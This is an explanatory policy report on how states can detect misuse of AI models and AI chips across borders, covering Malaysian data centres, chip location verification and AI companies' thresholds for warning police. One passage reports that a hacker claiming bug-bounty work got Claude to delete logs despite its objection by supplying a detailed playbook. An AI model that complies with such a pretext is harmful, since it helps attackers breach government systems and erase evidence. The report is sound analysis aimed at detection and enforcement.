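# Helping foreign jurisdictions detect misuse of AI models and compute

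## What counts as misuse, and who is able to see it

Foreign assistance in detecting AI misuse is help from governments and companies in one country that lets another country's authorities find out who is using AI to do harm on its territory or against its people. It is needed because the harm and the evidence are often in different countries. The most capable AI models, the chips that run them and the largest cloud services come mostly from the United States, while the victims of a fraud, or the building that holds the chips, can be anywhere.

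A supplier state is a country whose companies make the chips, run the clouds or develop the models. A host state is a country where a data centre stands. An assisted state lacks the means to detect misuse itself and receives help from outside. These roles can overlap. Malaysia, for example, is a host state with dozens of data centres, but it has few records of who uses them and so has good reason to seek assistance.

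### Misusing a model and misusing chips

Model misuse means using an AI model to cause harm or prepare to cause it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines for developers, gives the examples of developing chemical or biological weapons, hacking, and producing sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds scams, blackmail and influence campaigns. It finds that such crimes are well documented but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited, so no state can say with much confidence how many cases it is missing.

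Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found that an unknown person had used Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, to attack Mexican government systems for about a month from December 2025. According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The hacker claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected to an instruction to delete logs, but the hacker eventually got it to comply by giving it a detailed playbook. Mexico's tax authority checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, and the national electoral institute reported none either. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's description of the hacker's activity,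 though not necessarily its full list of breached agencies.

Searching a network for security holes is routine work if the owner has asked for it and a crime if not. As the bug-bounty story suggests, the request to the model can look much the same in either case.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Compute misuse is the use of AI chips for a harmful purpose, or their use by or on behalf of anyone the law bars from having them. These legal bars usually come from export controls, under which a state requires a licence to send certain goods to certain places or buyers. The United States, for example, places restrictions on selling its most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China.

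One alleged case involves Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated chips from Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The chips were in a data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, in the state of Johor. In November 2026 Washington put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other companies on a trade blacklist. YTL said it was "completely untrue" that its sites had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and described its role as supplying space, power, cooling and connectivity. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law very seriously.

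If the newspaper's account is right, no chip had to leave Malaysia for Alibaba to benefit. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, explains this practice, known as remote access, as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. The briefing also quotes earlier advice from the US Commerce Department that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them in nearby countries. In November 2026 the department issued a rule against the practice. It now holds that the ban had existed since 2023, a position that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.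 What counts as compute misuse can therefore depend on the date and on which country's law applies.

Governments have more reason to cooperate when misuse harms their own people. The Mexican case has Mexican victims, so any Mexican government would want to know about it. Remote access by a barred company may harm nobody in the host state, which gains rent, investment and tax from the data centre. The host state therefore has less reason to look closely, and its interest may depend mostly on its relations with Washington.

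### From the chip maker to the user

Several companies operate between the factory that makes the hardware and the person typing a request, and each sees only part of what happens. One firm can have more than one role. Google, for instance, rents out computing power and develops models.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders, direct customers, shipping papers | Later resale; the work the chips do |
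| Server seller | The buyer, the delivery address, export papers | Who uses the servers after delivery |
| Colocation operator, which houses and powers other firms' servers | The tenant, the space it rents, its power draw | The tenant's customers and their work |
| Cloud provider, which rents out computing power over a network | Account details, payments, network addresses, type of chip, chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use) | The customer's code and data |
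| Model developer | Account details, prompts, the model's answers | Who is behind a false or stolen account; what the user does elsewhere |

The user knows the purpose, and has every reason to hide it if it is criminal.

Colocation operators are the least able to see misuse, although their buildings are the easiest part of the chain for a host government to find. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says they may know little about who ultimately uses the machines they house. Malaysian law had never required them to disclose their customers, and confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Electricity use is a poor substitute for a customer list. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports that power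 data can expose a mismatch between the chips a site imported and what it runs, but that counting a site's AI chips from its power consumption alone is nearly impossible.

A cloud provider knows far more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with several of them, reports that providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and the network addresses customers connect from. They also record what hardware each customer rents and for how long. A customer can fake much of the identity information, but the record of chips and hours is very hard to falsify because the provider measures it for billing. The provider can use that record to infer roughly what kind of job is running, but it normally cannot inspect the code or the data. The industry deliberately designed its services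 this way because customers would not otherwise trust providers with confidential information.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to address the identity problem by having a company verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, much as a bank does before opening an account. Chip makers can also ask for these checks further down the supply chain. Nvidia requires some KYC information from its cloud partners and caps their Chinese business at 49 per cent of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The checks are only as reliable as the documents behind them, so a shell company with a respectable address may pass.

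The model developer has the closest view of model misuse because the harmful requests go through its servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the threat reports that AI companies now publish, describes how a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage broke into a North African government technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. But a developer can't always tell who is making the requests or see everything an attacker does. In another of Anthropic's cases, extortionists worked for about three weeks through a stolen access key, so the account details would have led to a victim. The Mexican hacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT when Claude ran into trouble. OpenAI says its tools refused to help, but each company had a record of only the hacker's exchanges with its own models.

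An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. Once the developer has released them, it can no longer observe or trace what people do with the model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. One of the two organisations behind that framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases such models itself. After release, only the user holds the prompts. The largest open-weight models still need a lot of computing power, so a user who rents it leaves billing records with a cloud provider, and those may be the only records.

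### Why the affected state holds so little

Part of the gap exists because governments have chosen not to collect this information, or at least have never had a reason to ask for it. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and has not obliged data centres to name their end users. In June 2025 its trade ministry confirmed that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under its Strategic Trade Act (Malay Mail, *Miti reviewing trade compliance, probing Chinese firm’s alleged use of Nvidia AI*, 2025). So when the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, the Malaysian government had no list of importers and asked the US government for one. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

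For model misuse, the records were never in the country. A person in one country uses a service run by a company in another, perhaps on servers in a third, and the harm may occur in a fourth. A national model does not necessarily change this. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon among the models that governments backed to depend less on foreign technology. Developers trained both on Amazon's cloud, so an American company holds the usage records for that work.

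The supplier state does not have a complete record of misuse to share. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes a US government that cannot see what happens on commercial clouds, and providers that have no binding duty to verify their customers or pass on what they know. Much of the information an assisted state would want is in company databases that no government has read.

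The affected state also cannot simply order the companies to hand over the information. A court order binds only those within the court's reach, so a foreign company with no office, staff or assets in the country can often ignore it. Its home state's law may also forbid it to disclose a user's messages. The formal alternative is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to obtain evidence on its behalf. The request must be tied to an investigation, and for compute misuse there may be none. Johari said in November 2026 that if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in the data centres, he could not see what law it could be investigated under, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia takes a neutral position on other countries' unilateral sanctions, so a breach of American export rules is not necessarily an offence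 there.

The Megaspeed affair also shows how governments can wait for one another. Johari first said Malaysia was not investigating because it had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from abroad. Singapore, which had looked into Megaspeed in 2025, said it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts, The Straits Times reported.

### Finding misuse and stopping it

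Detection means learning that misuse is happening and, if possible, who is behind it. Interdiction means stopping it by closing an account, cutting off computing power, seizing goods or making an arrest. Different parties often handle each. In the Mexican case, an Israeli firm detected the misuse and two American companies closed the accounts, while the Mexican agencies were still reporting that they had found nothing.

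Companies can cut off a customer quickly. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, since providers control their own hardware and already do it routinely. Providers cannot at present shut down one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because they would have to look at the code or data. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than a chip that has already shipped. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a provider can monitor and control how much each customer uses. But closing an account has a limited effect, because the user can open another one or move to an open-weight model. Only a state can arrest the user, and usually only the state where the user is. If the company acts before telling anybody, police may lose the chance to watch the suspect and identify accomplices.

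### Three kinds of help, and two sets of domestic controls

Help from abroad comes in three forms. The first is information, which covers a company's warning about a dangerous user, a list of chip buyers, the results of customer checks, and evidence that one state gathers for another. The second is access restrictions, in which a supplier state or its companies refuse to provide chips, computing power or accounts. The third is people and tools, which covers training, visiting specialists, and equipment or software that a state can use to do more of the detecting itself.

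Warnings, restrictions and training make different demands on the state that receives them. A warning does little good if nobody reads it or if the agency that receives it has no power to act. Restrictions can work without any effort by the assisted state, but they may also leave it uninformed. If an American supplier turns away a suspicious customer in Johor and doesn't share the reason, Malaysia learns nothing about who is operating on its territory. Training staff takes years, and they may then leave for better-paid jobs in the industry they were meant to monitor.

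The usual alternative to such help is domestic controls, which are rules that a state makes and enforces on companies and users within its own jurisdiction. The phrase causes confusion in this field because two states are involved. It can mean the supplier state's controls, such as US rules for chip exporters. It can also mean the assisted state's controls, such as the permits that Malaysia has required since July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country, or its planned law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import.

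The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule American officials expect exporters to keep records of the KYC checks that foreign data centres carry out, which extends a US domestic control into other countries. US controls can also shape a host country's own laws. Johari told a local newspaper that Malaysia's disclosure duty will apply only to chips subject to US export controls. Washington will therefore in effect decide which chips Malaysian officials are told about.

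## Taking stock of a state's chips, data centres and legal powers

Before a state asks for help from abroad, it has to work out what it can see and order by itself. Otherwise it can't tell a foreign government what is missing, and it may ask for something that one of its own agencies already has. The work is mostly clerical:

1. List the data centres on the territory and the controlled chips in them, meaning chips that a supplier state's export rules cover.
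2. For each site, find out who operates the building, who rents space in it and who owns the machines.
3. List the laws that let an agency demand records or stop a service.
4. Name one office that foreign governments and AI companies can contact.

A state's chip inventory needs to record each chip's model, serial number, importer, server maker and date of arrival. A count alone is not much use. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

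The list of laws needs similar detail. It should record whether each power lets officials compel a company to hand over records or only ask for them, whether it applies only once police suspect a particular offence, how long an order takes, and whether an order binds a company with no office in the country.

### Malaysia's missing customer list

Malaysia had to do much of this stocktaking in public in November 2026, after the Megaspeed affair drew attention to its data centres. Johari, the trade minister, said that 55 of 117 approved projects were operating, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). But The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Those customers could account for much of the sector. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia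 says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

The ministry could only ask for information because no law required disclosure, so operators had little reason to break their confidentiality agreements. Colocation operators may not have had the information anyway. Speedmatrix, for example, was a tenant that brought in its own servers and chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

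Other parts of the government did have some information. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida) keeps records that include data centre tenants. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that these records showed that one of the blacklisted companies, an Indonesian firm, was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. Trade officials also visit data centres as part of what the ministry calls regular monitoring, and have been to sites that Speedmatrix rents. It would make sense to pool what these agencies know before writing to Washington.

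Malaysia's clearest existing power is the export permit requirement it introduced in July 2025. Its rules also cover transit and transshipment, in which goods pass through Malaysia on the way elsewhere. The Straits Times dates the export, transit and transshipment requirements to July 2026, which could mean a second set of rules followed a year later, but The Jakarta Post, carrying the same report, gives July 2025. The earlier date is probably right, since it matches the permit rule that other reports describe.

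Export permits are hard to enforce without a record of imports, because officials cannot subtract the permitted exports to see which chips should still be in the country. Johari has said that some tenants rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. Servers containing advanced Nvidia chips were also reportedly found in Shanghai. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. If so, the permit rule was already several months old when they were shipped, and it did not keep them out of China.

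The power to stop a service looks weaker. After Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix and the other companies, Mida prepared to advise data centre operators not to host them or lease them space, but Tan's article mentions no order compelling operators to comply. The Digital Ministry was still studying whether it could use existing law against the re-export of restricted chips, which suggests the government was unsure how far its permit rule went. Even basic reporting duties are missing. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, said that if a flood damaged a data centre, the operator would not have to tell the authorities.

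A foreign official with a tip about a Malaysian site might also have been unsure whom to call. The trade ministry was checking with Customs for re-exports, Mida was writing to operators, the Digital Ministry was drafting new legislation, and Johari referred questions about the police investigation to the home minister. The data centre task force that Johari and Gobind jointly chair would be an obvious place for a single contact point.

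### What the planned disclosure law would add

Malaysia's planned law would cover electricity use and chip numbers, and would also require companies that want to build a data centre to name its operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*. Separately, the Digital Ministry expects to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The ministers have not made clear how this bill relates to the planned law. Johari says his ministry is already gathering customer information, but operators can presumably decline to provide it until a law is in force.

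The law's value will depend on details that Johari has not publicly settled. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that he did not specify whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect sites. If operators have to report only a total, one could import 5,000 chips, ship 2,000 of them abroad and replace those with older ones without changing the reported number. The duty also covers only chips under US export controls, so it would do little to help officials detect a fraud gang running a small open-weight model on ordinary hardware.

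Confidentiality is easier to deal with. The MBSB analyst Royce Tan recommends a secure reporting channel that lets the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. This might satisfy operators, but a colocation company still can't report names it doesn't know, so tenants at those sites would also have to be required to report.

### Singapore's 22 per cent and 1 per cent

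Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said of advanced chips, "We know exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself," according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He also offered to help US officials carry out checks there.

Nvidia's revenue figures for a country don't show how many of its chips were shipped there. In the third quarter of 2024, customers billed in Singapore provided 22 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, but products physically shipped to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Nvidia attributed revenue to the place where a customer was billed, and multinational companies often pay from a regional office and have the goods sent elsewhere. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, explained this to Parliament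 in February 2025, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*.

About 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue was billed to Singapore, but less than 1 per cent came from hardware delivered there. Even if all of that hardware was also billed to Singapore, more than 95 per cent of the Singapore billings were for products that went to other countries. The 1 per cent figure is a share of Nvidia's total revenue, although news reports sometimes loosely describe it as the share of chips "used" in Singapore.

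The chips that did arrive went mainly to large companies and the Singapore government. Tracking a modest number of chips with owners like these is manageable, so Wong's claim is plausible. However, it covers only the chips in Singapore, not the far larger number that companies there pay for. Wong has acknowledged that Singapore does not have full information on where those chips end up, according to The Business Times' *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

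A trading hub needs two lists, one of the chips in the country and one of the chips that local companies buy for delivery elsewhere. It also needs to know whether its laws cover the chips on the second list. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers brokering as well as transfers, but it follows multilateral export control regimes. Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral rules.

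### Papers, power meters and visits

A list that depends on what companies declare needs an independent check, and import papers are the obvious place to start. Avellar and Grunewald suggest taking a random sample of chips and tracing each one to its final site through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership.

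The sales chain is also long. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and small resellers. Johari has urged Nvidia to be open about its buyers, but Nvidia's customer list might not include the final buyer of a server that another company built. Malaysia would also have to ask the server makers and distributors.

Electricity records are a poor guide to the number of chips in a data centre. Suppose the AI chips in a hall draw 7 megawatts. At their rated power, that could mean 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Tom's Hardware rates at 700 watts each, or 7,000 of the newer B200s at 1,000 watts. Chips often run below their rating, so the hall could hold more of either. The metered total also includes other processors, storage, network equipment and cooling. Still, a site that has imported 10,000 chips and draws almost no power is worth visiting, although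 the owner may not have installed them yet.

Satellite images can help a state find large data centres, which are hard to hide from above. Repeated images can reveal construction or new cooling equipment at an unregistered site, but they do not show which chips are inside.

The remaining option is on-site inspection, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective. But inspections are slow and expensive, and a determined company can fake what inspectors see. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro replaced machines they had already shipped to China with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check the identity of the people who meet them and test that the machines work. Video tours cost less, but they are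 easier to fake.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips are in another country would have trouble meeting the deadline. A host state could run the same test through its own customs offices if it had a register of serial numbers.

### Chips that report their location

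Some chips can help to show where they are. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains how it would work. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, exchanges messages with the chip. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a simple limit:

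D = 200 × T

Here T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. Each server's measurement places the chip inside a circle, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be near Kuala Lumpur, and a signal from it takes 2 milliseconds to reach a server in the city. The chip can be no more than 400 kilometres from the server. A signal from Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, would take more than 18 milliseconds.

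A slow answer proves much less, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore fail the test. Regulators could base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no cheater's signal can exceed. But after some experiments with real network times, IAPS expected that chips that really were nearby might then fail the test in more than half of cases.

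The method can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and on how many landmark servers are nearby. That is usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but much less useful for telling Malaysia from Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 kilometres from Singapore and Johor's data centres are just across a narrow strait. GPS is far more precise, but reception is poor inside data centres, and researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment.

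Timing checks can fail in other ways:

- A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer, so the method misses diversion on the way to a data centre.
- An owner can delay the replies to blur the chip's position, or use a fast private fibre line to make it seem closer than it is.
- An attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the measurements.
- Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and leave a decoy to answer while the real chip goes elsewhere.

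Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to solve the decoy problem by identifying each chip from tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes parts of the chip race one another and records the order in which they finish. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 1 per cent would be 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel recognise that variation in running time could conceal that a chip had been moved, and they say the method needs more research before anyone relies on it.

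The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location checks potentially brittle and untested at scale. But developers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At that price, location checks seem worth having as a first alarm. If a chip stops responding, or its responses suddenly slow down, inspectors know where to go first.

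### The US bill and Nvidia's own tool

US law does not yet require location checks but may soon. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last senior lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass that package, which it has done every year for half a century.

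*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), an earlier text from June, would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to issue a final rule. Companies might be able to comply through timing checks, regular on-site audits or statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, so the law would not necessarily require a tracker on every chip. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware. It appears to apply when chips are exported or change hands, so it might miss chips already installed.

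The June text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This is close to the list Malaysia has been asking for, but the United States would hold it, and Malaysia would still have to request access.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives had privately said that they could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that they never put it in writing.

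On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own monitoring software. The program checks which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The program already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery.

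Nvidia has offered its Fleet Intelligence software for free since May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The software can help an honest operator account for its chips, but a smuggler has no reason to run it. It does not send its data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips on its own, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, citing TechCrunch. A host state could still require a data centre to run the software as a condition of its licence, and ask to see the same results that US auditors see.

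### Turning the gaps into requests

| If the state lacks | It can ask | For |
|---|---|---|
| A list of chip importers | The supplier state, chip makers, server makers and distributors | Shipments to the country, with buyer, model, serial numbers and date |
| The names of a tenant's customers | The tenant first, then the supplier state | Customer records, including any KYC checks that exporters hold |
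| The destination of chips that local companies buy for use abroad | The seller and the destination state | Delivery addresses and proof of arrival |
| Proof that chips are still in place | The chip maker and the supplier state | Location results and joint inspections |
| Inspectors who can recognise a fake server | A partner government | Training or visiting specialists |
| Power over records held abroad | The state where the company is based | A contact for urgent cases and the rules for a formal request |
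| Power to stop a harmful service | A state that already has such a law, and the cloud provider | Help with drafting, and voluntary action in the meantime |
| Warnings about dangerous users of AI models | AI companies | A named person at each company, and agreement to send warnings to the state's contact office |

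## Getting warnings from AI companies about dangerous users

AI companies usually decide for themselves whether to warn a government about a user. Most of this process happens before any official hears of the case, so an agency that wants warnings needs to know how companies find dangerous users and at what stages cases get dropped.

### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT. Software does the first sorting. Classifiers are trained to recognise certain kinds of content, and other programs compare files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. OpenAI also accepts reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

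Trained staff then read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and check for patterns in the user's behaviour. They need this context because a question about guns could come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack. They may dismiss the flag, close the account or ask for a closer look.

When OpenAI closes an account, the user can appeal. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. Finding the other accounts is difficult. Anthropic caught one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. In another case, it linked two groups of accounts used to monitor Chinese dissidents after finding that both relied on the same technical infrastructure.

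Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, rating the risk against set criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

Someone then has to work out which police force to contact. This can be difficult because users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, for example, but Iranian propagandists reached Claude with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They would have been much harder to locate if they hadn't repeatedly named their locations and institutions in their chats.

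### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police. It referred users only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning, The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports.

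On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), the attack wounded another 27 people. OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack, eight months after the company had banned her account. Once her name was public, the company also found that she had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

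Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. She wrote that the company would report the June account under the new criteria. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

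OpenAI had started working on the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If so, nobody seems to have applied the new criteria to the June account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon soon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the RCMP. Any state that persuades a company to lower its threshold should ask for the same review, because the company will already hold cases that meet the new threshold.

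The letter did not satisfy Canadian politicians. Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The Logic reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort" to the people affected, and that federal ministers had already threatened to make the changes compulsory through two planned bills on privacy and online harms.

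In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), people who were present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in San Francisco on 2 September, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety. British Columbia filed its own suit there on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses the company of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. The province wants OpenAI to cover costs including a new school, and says the company has refused to show it the conversations.

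Both sides have reasons to care where the cases are heard. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, says California is the right place because OpenAI made its decision there. In the families' cases, OpenAI has asked the judge to send the matter to Canada, where the police, the mental health providers and much of the evidence are, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A Canadian court would also probably award much less money, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

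British Columbia argues that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings, which is possible but hard to establish. OpenAI had not published the conversations or given them to the Canadian government, so outsiders could not judge how alarming they were. The attack also came eight months after the ban, and officers might have visited and found nothing they could act on.

But the police had already been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, which OpenAI presumably did not know. Violent fantasies in a chat and a history of mental health visits are each weak evidence, but together they might have persuaded an officer to investigate further. This seems to be the best argument for a lower reporting threshold, since a company that waits until the chat alone proves an imminent danger will withhold cases where police files could have supplied the missing evidence.

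OpenAI says it is cautious because it has to protect its users' privacy as well as public safety. Lawyers for the families allege that the company kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". They also claim that it tells banned users how to return to the service. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, the worry about thousands of reports has a mathematical basis.

### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

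Take a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, which is about the number that OpenAI gave for itself in September 2026. Suppose that one user in a million is planning real violence, and that the software flags every one of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. These rates are only illustrative, but they give:

Real threats flagged = 1,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,200

False alarms = 1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = about 1,200,000

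Only about one flag in a thousand is real, even though the software is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless users. The general formula is:

Share of flags that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

p is the share of users who are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous users that the software catches, and f is the share of harmless users that it wrongly flags. Because p is so small, the share of flagged users who are actually dangerous depends mostly on f. For half of them to be dangerous, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

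People have to do the rest of the sorting. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, 1.2 million flags take 100,000 hours, or a full working week for 2,500 people. Suppose these reviewers clear 99 per cent of the false alarms, and a second team investigates the remaining flags and clears 95 per cent of the false alarms among them. Suppose also that each team wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real threats it sees.

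| Stage | Real threats left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flags | 1,200 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first review | 1,080 | 12,000 | 8% |
| After the investigation | 972 | 600 | 62% |

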